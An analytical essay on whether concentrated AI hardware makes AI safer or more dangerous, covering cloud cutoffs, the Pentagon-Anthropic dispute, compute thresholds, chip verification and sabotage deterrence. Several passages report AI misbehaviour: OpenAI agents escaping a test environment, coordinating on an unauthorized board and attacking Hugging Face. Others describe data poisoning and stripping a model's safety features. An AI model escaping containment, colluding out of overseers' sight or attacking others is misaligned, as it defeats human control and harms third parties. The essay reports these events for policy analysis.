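In an emergency, the notice period might not matter. If a tenant were preparing a coup, the building's owner could cut the power the same day, provided it knew what the tenant was doing.

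#### A cloud company and its customer

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft forbids this use and did not know about it. Its investigators checked the company's own accounts and messages but not the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised customers privacy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access.

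On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, but the Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services. The unit seems to have moved the recordings by then. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, report that the data left Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to their request for comment. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also mentions the reported plan to use a competing cloud.

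The cutoff was the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war in Gaza, but it may have done little to stop the surveillance. A cloud company that refuses a customer has real power only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Unit 8200 mainly needed storage, which many companies sell. A developer that needed 200,000 AI chips during a shortage would have much more trouble finding another supplier.

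#### A government and a developer

A government could try to commandeer a cluster, or the AI that runs on it. The US government came closest to this in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either but didn't want a private company to constrain military action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to agree, and officials warned that they might invoke the Defense Production Act.

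The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. It could make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers, but the government has never used it to force a company to make a product the company considers unsafe, according to Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* adds that the law doesn't typically permit the government to seize companies, and that past presidents have used it mainly for hardware and industrial capacity.

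The law therefore seems to give the government a better claim to chips than to a model's behavior. Ordering a cloud company to give the Pentagon's work priority on its chips would resemble earlier uses of the law, unlike ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude. But with only the chips, the government would still need a developer willing to supply a model, or would have to use an open-weight one.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation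 2–1. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so a defense system relying on Claude might fail when the military needed it, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

The case was still open in late November. The government had asked the full appeals court not to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

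This dispute counts against the claim that hardware decides who directs the best AI. Anthropic owned almost none of the chips it used, yet it could refuse the Pentagon because it controlled how Claude was trained. But its refusal had limited effect, because the Pentagon could get AI from other companies. When the ultimatum came, all of Anthropic's main competitors were supplying a new internal military network.

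The government might go further in a war. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, has warned AI companies that the government will nationalize their technology if they take people's jobs and refuse to help the military. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if a government project built human-level AI, but that this didn't seem very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

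#### A country that hosts foreign chips

The recordings in the Microsoft case were stored in the Netherlands, so Dutch authorities had legal power over the data center. But an Israeli unit apparently moved the data out, and an American company decided which services to stop. A host government can't use its power over a data center if it doesn't know what is happening inside.

A host government could also seize a foreign company's machines. It would get valuable chips, but the owner could probably delete or lock its models first. The host could run open-weight models instead, and with enough chips it might run very many copies. But the American government could then block new chips and spare parts, and the host would probably have trouble attracting another data center. Seizure makes the most sense for a government that badly needs computing power now and cares less about the next five years.

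### Police, courts and officials

All these disputes took place in countries where the state still had the police, the courts and the army. Controlling a million chips doesn't give a chief executive the power to arrest anyone. A cluster is also an easy target because it is huge, can't move and needs as much electricity as a city. Police could surround it, or a utility could cut off its power.

This is a good reply to the fear that a company will seize power with the kind of AI available in 2026. To defeat the state, a company would probably need AI that could build weapons in secret or take over the army's machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe both possibilities, but building weapons in secret would require factories, materials and robots as well as chips.

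The objection does not apply to people who command the police. Forethought names heads of state and military officials among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup. They can demand access to the best AI on national security grounds, and they have a lawful reason to ask military AI to obey them. They might not need a sudden coup. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes while ignoring those of supporters.

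Officials can use clusters to gain political power without owning them, as long as they have authority over the companies that do. So state control over private clusters reduces the danger from companies but can increase the danger from the state. That danger then depends on whether courts, legislatures and civil servants can still refuse an official's orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write limits on government use into their contracts and train their models to follow the law even when an official orders otherwise. The appeals court's ruling makes this harder because, if it stands, the Pentagon can exclude a company for building such limits into a model. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments should decide how armies fight, because a company that could veto military operations would have great political power without being accountable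 to voters. But if officials can exclude every developer that sets limits, they will be using AI without such limits.

### Lobbying

Companies can also gain political power without replacing the state's staff, by persuading politicians to change the rules. While Jensen Huang was campaigning to sell Nvidia's chips to China, the Trump administration reversed its restrictions on the H20 and then moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

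The order of events fits with Nvidia's lobbying having worked, but doesn't prove that it did. Officials may have accepted Huang's argument on its merits, or wanted something to use in bargaining with China. Some important decisions have also gone against Nvidia, including the November 2026 rule on remote access, which analysts expected to cost the company far more than it was earning from licensed sales to China.

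The US government now also has a financial stake in the industry it regulates. According to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), it bought 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 and became the company's largest shareholder. By November 2026 it owned stakes in 40 companies. The 25% tariff on Nvidia's licensed chips for China would raise about $600 million on one quarter's sales. The government collects trillions of dollars in tax, so it is far from depending on chip income. But when a government owns part of a chipmaker, its officials have a reason to favor that company over its competitors.

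Voters can push back. Gina Hinojosa won the election for governor of Texas in November 2026 after calling for a pause in approvals of new data centers, and shares in SpaceX and Tesla fell after the elections. A pause would hurt companies that still need to build, including SpaceX, which is expanding in Texas. But it would also limit the supply of clusters, which could raise rents for existing ones. Palihapitiya predicted that SpaceX could triple Anthropic's rent, assuming that newly elected governors would slow construction.

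## The argument that fewer holders make AI safer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI see an advantage in concentrated hardware, because a few holders are easier to supervise than many and may find it easier to agree on limits among themselves. In 2026, a regulator who wanted to check every frontier training run outside China would have had to visit about five companies. If fifty companies could do such runs, the regulator would need more inspectors and would be more likely to miss a run.

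In 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the case for supervising AI through its hardware. They argue that chips have four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people mostly lack:

- Chips are detectable, because large clusters fill whole buildings and draw tens of megawatts.
- They are excludable, since an owner can lock others out.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good way to count talent.
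- They come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments have tracked uranium and the equipment for enriching it for decades, yet each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. EUV machines have only one.

These properties help governments in three ways. They make computing more visible, since cloud companies could report very large jobs. They help governments allocate compute, for example by giving more to researchers who work on defenses. They also help with enforcement, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Some enforcement ideas are speculative, such as chips that stop working when a license expires or that start a very large job only after several parties approve it with cryptographic keys. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

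Most safety law regulates how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that would not be enough for AI. A single copy of a model can run on little hardware, so regulators could never find every copy. The harm can also spread far from the computer running the model, for instance if the model designs a pathogen and someone shares the design.

The argument that fewer holders make AI safer needs four premises:

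1. The most dangerous AI models take an enormous amount of compute to create.
2. Outsiders can find that much compute and tell what it is doing.
3. So few people hold it that a government, or the holders themselves, can get all of them to comply.
4. Whoever gains this control uses it to reduce the danger and doesn't do more harm with it than they prevent.

### What a large training run needs

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting line in President Biden's 2023 order, takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds on H100s. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs

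(2.5 × 10¹¹) ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 H100s.

Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw about 10.2 kilowatts each, so the chips need about 37 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. That is roughly the demand of 34,000 American homes. At $5.60 an hour for each chip, a price that Sastry and colleagues used, renting them would cost about $390 million. (They say such a run would cost "no less than $100 million", but their sum prices a run only a fifth as large.)

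A company would struggle to hide a project of this size from a domestic regulator. It needs a grid connection and building permits, many suppliers know about the project, and satellites can photograph the site. But photographs don't show what the chips are computing, and most large data centers in 2024 did mainly non-AI work.

The same capability becomes easier to hide each year. In the table below, the compute it requires falls by two-thirds each year, which is the lower of the two rates that researchers cite most. Each year's new chips also do 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's.

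| Years later | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 37 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 7.7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 0.3 MW |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead, the power needed drops to about 2.3 megawatts after a single year.

Frontier training runs keep growing, so a government concerned only with the most capable models can keep monitoring the largest clusters. But if it is concerned about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it has to monitor more sites every year, including smaller ones.

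Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, an amount 29 H100s could perform in 100 days. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences. Changing a finished model can take even less computing power. Researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one GPU and $200. The first premise therefore holds for new general abilities when they first appear at the frontier, but not for many specialized models or for anything people can do with weights they already have.

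### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have still based legal duties on the amount of compute used in training, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts but can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

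Efficiency gains quickly make these thresholds less effective. If a new ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer could build an equally able model below California's threshold within eight months and below the European one within three years.

Legislators can lower the threshold, but then it covers more developers. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A developer can reach 10²⁴ with 290 H100s in 100 days, which many universities and startups could manage. Regulators would then lose the advantage that drew them to hardware, which was having only a small number of companies to watch.

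Training-compute thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can often give better answers if it works on each question for longer, or if the user runs many copies and picks the best result. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then spends a hundred times the usual compute on each hard question. The model may match a rival trained well above 10²⁶, but its training total is still 9 × 10²⁵. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold, and it can change the threshold, but these powers help only if officials learn about the model some other way.

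State thresholds also face a political threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*.

### Finding the chips

A government that secretly breaks an international agreement is much harder to police than a company that breaks domestic law, because the company's employees may report it and its executives don't want to go to prison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other, and concludes that inspectors should track chips rather than look for secret data centers.

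Their main reason is that a cheat could spread one training run over many sites. Six clusters of 5,000 H100s are enough for the 100-day run above, and each cluster draws only about 6 megawatts. The American navy alone has at least 100 reactors that could each power several such clusters. Google has already trained a large model across more than one data center. A determined government would still pay for a split run if it cost 30% more than a normal one.

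Advanced chips are easier to track from the point of manufacture, because fewer than 20 factories can make them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and put cameras in the data centers that receive them. Alternatively, a chip could prove its location by replying to signals from servers in known places, since the delay before it replies limits how far away it can be. This requires a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

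Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought enough chips into China for between 10 and 55 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. This shows how many chips can be smuggled despite American export licensing, even with one company making most of them. It doesn't show that an international chip registry would fail, because none existed.

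#### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to learn what the chips are computing, ideally without seeing trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the data center records every job and inspectors rerun a sample to check the records. The inspectors then add up the time that is unaccounted for. If a site with 5,000 H100s can account for 90% of its time, the missing 10% comes to 50,000 chip-days over 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, so a cheater would have to combine the missing time from 58 such sites.

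Rerunning the sample would require a computer that each government trusts the other has not tampered with, and no such computer exists. A simpler method limits the connections between chips. Chips could be arranged in groups of 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would be enough to send answers to users but not to take part in a large training run.

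Scher and Thiergart think most of these methods need years of development, though human inspectors could replace some of the methods if governments let them in. They also think verification would be easier if fewer governments had large stocks of chips, because inspectors would need permission from fewer of them. They suggest tax incentives for universities and startups to move their chips into large data centers.

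So the second premise is fairly strong for a company that wants to stay within the law and weak for a government that doesn't.

### A treaty that limits chips

The most demanding proposal comes from MIRI, which believes that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would work as follows:

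- Nobody may do a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- People may keep using existing models, but research that leads toward superintelligence, or that would help people evade inspection, becomes illegal.

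The ban would have covered several models that already existed in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 16-chip limit slows secret training but doesn't prevent it. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. If algorithms kept improving, five years of work on 16 chips could produce a model much more capable than one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research. Without that restriction, they say, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a separate proposal, would instead let an international agency lower the compute limit as algorithms improved.

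Restricting research gives up much of what made hardware attractive to regulators, because ideas are hard to count and people can't be kept from using them. The treaty would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find forbidden work. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the argument again relies on a small number of holders, in this case of knowledge instead of hardware.

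They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with easier steps, such as sharing information. They also argue that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

### What coordination produced in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. This suggests that a developer that loses control of its model can stop its own training. But because OpenAI acted alone, the pause is little evidence of whether a few competing holders can agree on limits and stop together.

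Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to extend such restraint to the whole industry in an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He did not ask for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they examine training as well as finished models.
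2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, export controls keep advanced chips from China so that a slower pace doesn't cost the United States its lead.

The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Fifty chief executives would probably not have responded as quickly. But the leaders did not all endorse the same thing. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

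Musk's version would not have prevented the July attack, because about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Sastry and colleagues had warned that a model used only inside its developer may be more dangerous than a released one, since it may have access to private code and even its own weights.

#### Competitors who agree to slow down

Amodei's second step, a joint slowdown, may be illegal. A court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to Holland & Knight, a law that protects joint research offers only limited protection. Miller reports that Amodei asked for a waiver.

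Antitrust officials worry most about markets with few competitors, because a few companies can fix prices more easily than many can. Developers could also agree on safety limits more easily if there were few of them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply with the rules. That is a fair worry about a private agreement, and Anthropic does stand to gain. The worry applies less to a law that exempts small developers, as California's does for its heaviest duties. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow development, because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate.

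Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The document says it may make sense to write these measures into law later. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

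Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord's signatories include all five of the largest frontier developers but only two of the five largest owners of AI chips, Google and Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, made no commitment. So the accord has few signatories because few companies train frontier models. It makes little use of the power to cut off hardware, which Sastry and colleagues describe, and its four layers neither limit training compute nor require companies to report it.

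The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies and the White House added dates. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date.

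The accord was probably easier to reach because so few companies had to sign it, but that wasn't the only cause. The July attack had frightened the industry, and Eastland cites a poll taken shortly before the November elections in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI. A year earlier, the same few companies had no such agreement. Having few holders may make an agreement easier to reach once they want one, but they need some other reason to want it.

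With few developers, a slowdown is also easier for one of them to undermine. If one of five ignores it, that developer may take the lead, so the other four have a strong reason to keep up. With fifty developers, the other 49 could still set the pace. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, pushes its rivals to go faster by competing at the frontier, whatever example it sets on safety.

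The evidence from 2026 supports the third premise for modest promises that require little sacrifice, but nobody secured an enforceable limit on the pace of development or any Chinese commitment to slow down.

### Privacy and abuse

The hardest premise to defend is that whoever gains this control will use it well. Records of computing jobs can reveal trade secrets and personal information. If chips contain a remote off switch, a hacker could use it too. Officials could refuse compute to critics, and established companies might persuade them to refuse it to competitors. Sastry and colleagues, who call compute governance "a double-edged sword", raise all these dangers themselves.

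Sastry and colleagues mainly reply that governments should leave ordinary computing alone. In 2022, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was an AI chip for data centers. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who buy enormous amounts of compute without learning anything about their other customers. Future chips might let an inspector check whether a job followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. Sastry and colleagues also want courts and internal watchdogs to be able to correct officials, and they want controls only where the possible harm is too great for anyone to compensate for afterward.

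This is a good answer at 10²⁶ FLOP, a scale that Sastry and colleagues say no consumer, university laboratory or startup would reach. It gets weaker as the threshold falls. Under MIRI's treaty, monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP, which three H100s can reach in 100 days, so a graduate student could need a permit. As training becomes more efficient, any compute rule that targets a fixed capability needs a lower threshold, which makes it harder over time to both protect privacy and catch dangerous models.

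Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism differently. They accept that a government could abuse the power to inspect data centers and track researchers, but think the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, they expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear publications, and that joint control by several countries would limit abuse.

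The comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. The surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, while the danger it is meant to prevent might be decades away or never come. The draft also gives an executive council the power to change its rules, and the council would start with only two members, the United States and China. People in other countries would be subject to the treaty's chip limits, but their governments would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

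## The argument that fewer holders make AI more dangerous

A regulator can watch five companies more easily than fifty, but a mistake at one of the five affects far more of the world's AI. Critics of concentration also argue that a few enormous clusters are attractive targets for thieves and armies, alarm rival governments, and leave almost nobody outside the companies able to check the companies' claims. Spreading chip ownership would address only some of these worries, because some concern the number of models in wide use and others the number of sites or developers.

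### One fault in many copies

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy misreads a certain kind of drug label, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, the others will tend to do the same. Pharmacists also make mistakes, but thousands of them rarely make the same one at the same time.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that forces its users to stop work until the developer fixes it. If one model does all the work in an industry, the chance that everything stops is 1%. If ten models share the work equally and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, but a failure usually stops only a tenth of the work. The expected loss of work is 1% in both cases. Ten models are safer only if losing all the work at once is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. That is probably true of hospitals,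 which can send patients to one another when only a few are affected, but less clearly true of advertising agencies.

A saboteur could also corrupt a language model by poisoning its training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes research which found that this takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set is. A bigger training set therefore gives little protection, and an attack on the most popular model would reach the most people.

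METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board. One incident can't show how often copies of the same model would misbehave together in ordinary use, or whether a mixture of models would have behaved better.

The best reply is that models from different companies don't fail independently either, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text from the web, and some train their models on one another's outputs. The developer of a single widely used model can also correct a fault everywhere with one update. This worry has little to do with who owns the chips, because a thousand companies that run the same open-weight model on their own hardware all share its faults.

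### Clusters as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its sites in a region into separate zones so that customers can switch if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking and payment services went down. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

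In October, Ukrainian drones attacked the Russian technology company Yandex. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but the drones hit three in four days, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. Mint's *Decoded* notes that these sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips, which Russia will struggle to replace under export controls. About 80% of Russia's data centers are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones, according to an estimate in Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*.

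Large AI clusters are easier to hit than ordinary cloud sites and cost more to lose. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, well above Epoch AI's 2025 figure. At that price, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana would cost nearly $38 billion, since it draws about 751 megawatts. An attacker can stop the chips without destroying them by damaging the cooling or power equipment. Iran also threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but didn't attack it.

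Spreading work over many sites effectively protects services that can move. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud and can shift to another country after an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. A developer with spare chips elsewhere could keep a finished model running in the same way. Moving a large training run is harder, because its chips must exchange results constantly.

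Running a model at more sites helps protect against drones, but it also gives thieves more places to try to steal the weights, because each site needs a usable copy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that watches a rival build far larger clusters may hurry its own developers along, or it may try to damage the rival's clusters. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed turning the threat of damage into a system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument runs as follows:

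1. A state that alone had superintelligence could build weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger anyway.
2. Those rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
3. They could stop the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centers that are hard to put underground, companies guard their secrets badly, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
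4. A state that tried to get superintelligence first should therefore expect sabotage, and expecting it should make the state hold back.

Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AIs would clearly justify disruption. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as an escalation.

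Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens a strike before a project succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and assume it is racing for superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

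Mistakes like this could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 2% of large chip purchases are part of a real bid for superintelligence, and spies flag 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 purchases, they would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless purchases, so about 84% of their alarms would be false.

Spies could also miss a real bid. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because it owed much to better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, such threats depend on governments being able to detect some level of progress and stop it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

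Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to sabotage them whatever anyone recommends, so agreeing on rules would be safer. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit.

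This is a good answer if governments are already moving toward sabotage. Mazarr doubts that they are. He thinks American and Chinese officials see the competition as gradual, and he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment when a strike would be worth a war. If he is right, an official policy of sabotage would create much of the danger it is supposed to manage.

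The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would press on at all costs if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, protecting the project against sabotage would take money and time, and threats aimed at particular methods could steer developers toward safer ones.

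Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That may overstate the difficulty, because 13 large American sites held the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips in late 2025, and damage to a few of them could delay the biggest training runs. Ukraine has shown that a country can strike a nuclear-armed country's data centers without starting a nuclear war. But Ukraine was already fighting Russia, and Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. An American or Chinese strike in peacetime would be a much larger escalation.

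MAIM works best if AI depends on a few exposed clusters. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience over racing or enforced limits. Dispersal would make a first strike less tempting, but inspectors would find it harder to verify a treaty. Partial protection could be worse than none, since *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

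### Money already committed

Critics of large hardware commitments fear that the bills push developers to release models before they are ready. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month. If safety tests delayed its next model by three months, Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion in the meantime.

But Anthropic would owe the same rent if it released the model on time, and its chips could keep serving older models during a delay. Waiting costs it the extra revenue the new model would have earned. If that is $1 billion a month, a three-month delay costs $3 billion. A company with plenty of cash can weigh that loss against the harm a bad release might do, but one that needs new loans to pay its rent may not be able to wait. The pressure to release therefore depends on debt as well as on the size of the cluster.

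OpenAI paused some training after the July attack, which shows that a developer with enormous commitments can still stop. But it did so after a public disaster, and private doubt about a model might not have been enough. Having fewer developers could also reduce the pressure to keep training, because customers of a sole supplier can't leave for a competitor during a pause.

### Checking what developers say

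Suppose a developer claims that its new training method stops models from deceiving their users. A rival with similar hardware could train a model the same way and test the claim. A university couldn't afford to, since renting the chips for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $390 million. If the few companies that could repeat the work merged or agreed not to criticize each other, outsiders would have to trust the developer's claim.

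Outsiders can check many other claims with far less compute. A thorough test might give a trained model 10,000 tasks and let it use a million tokens on each. A model of GPT-5's estimated size would use 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the whole test would take between 10²¹ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is at most 0.006% of the compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and a few dozen H100s could finish the test in under two weeks.

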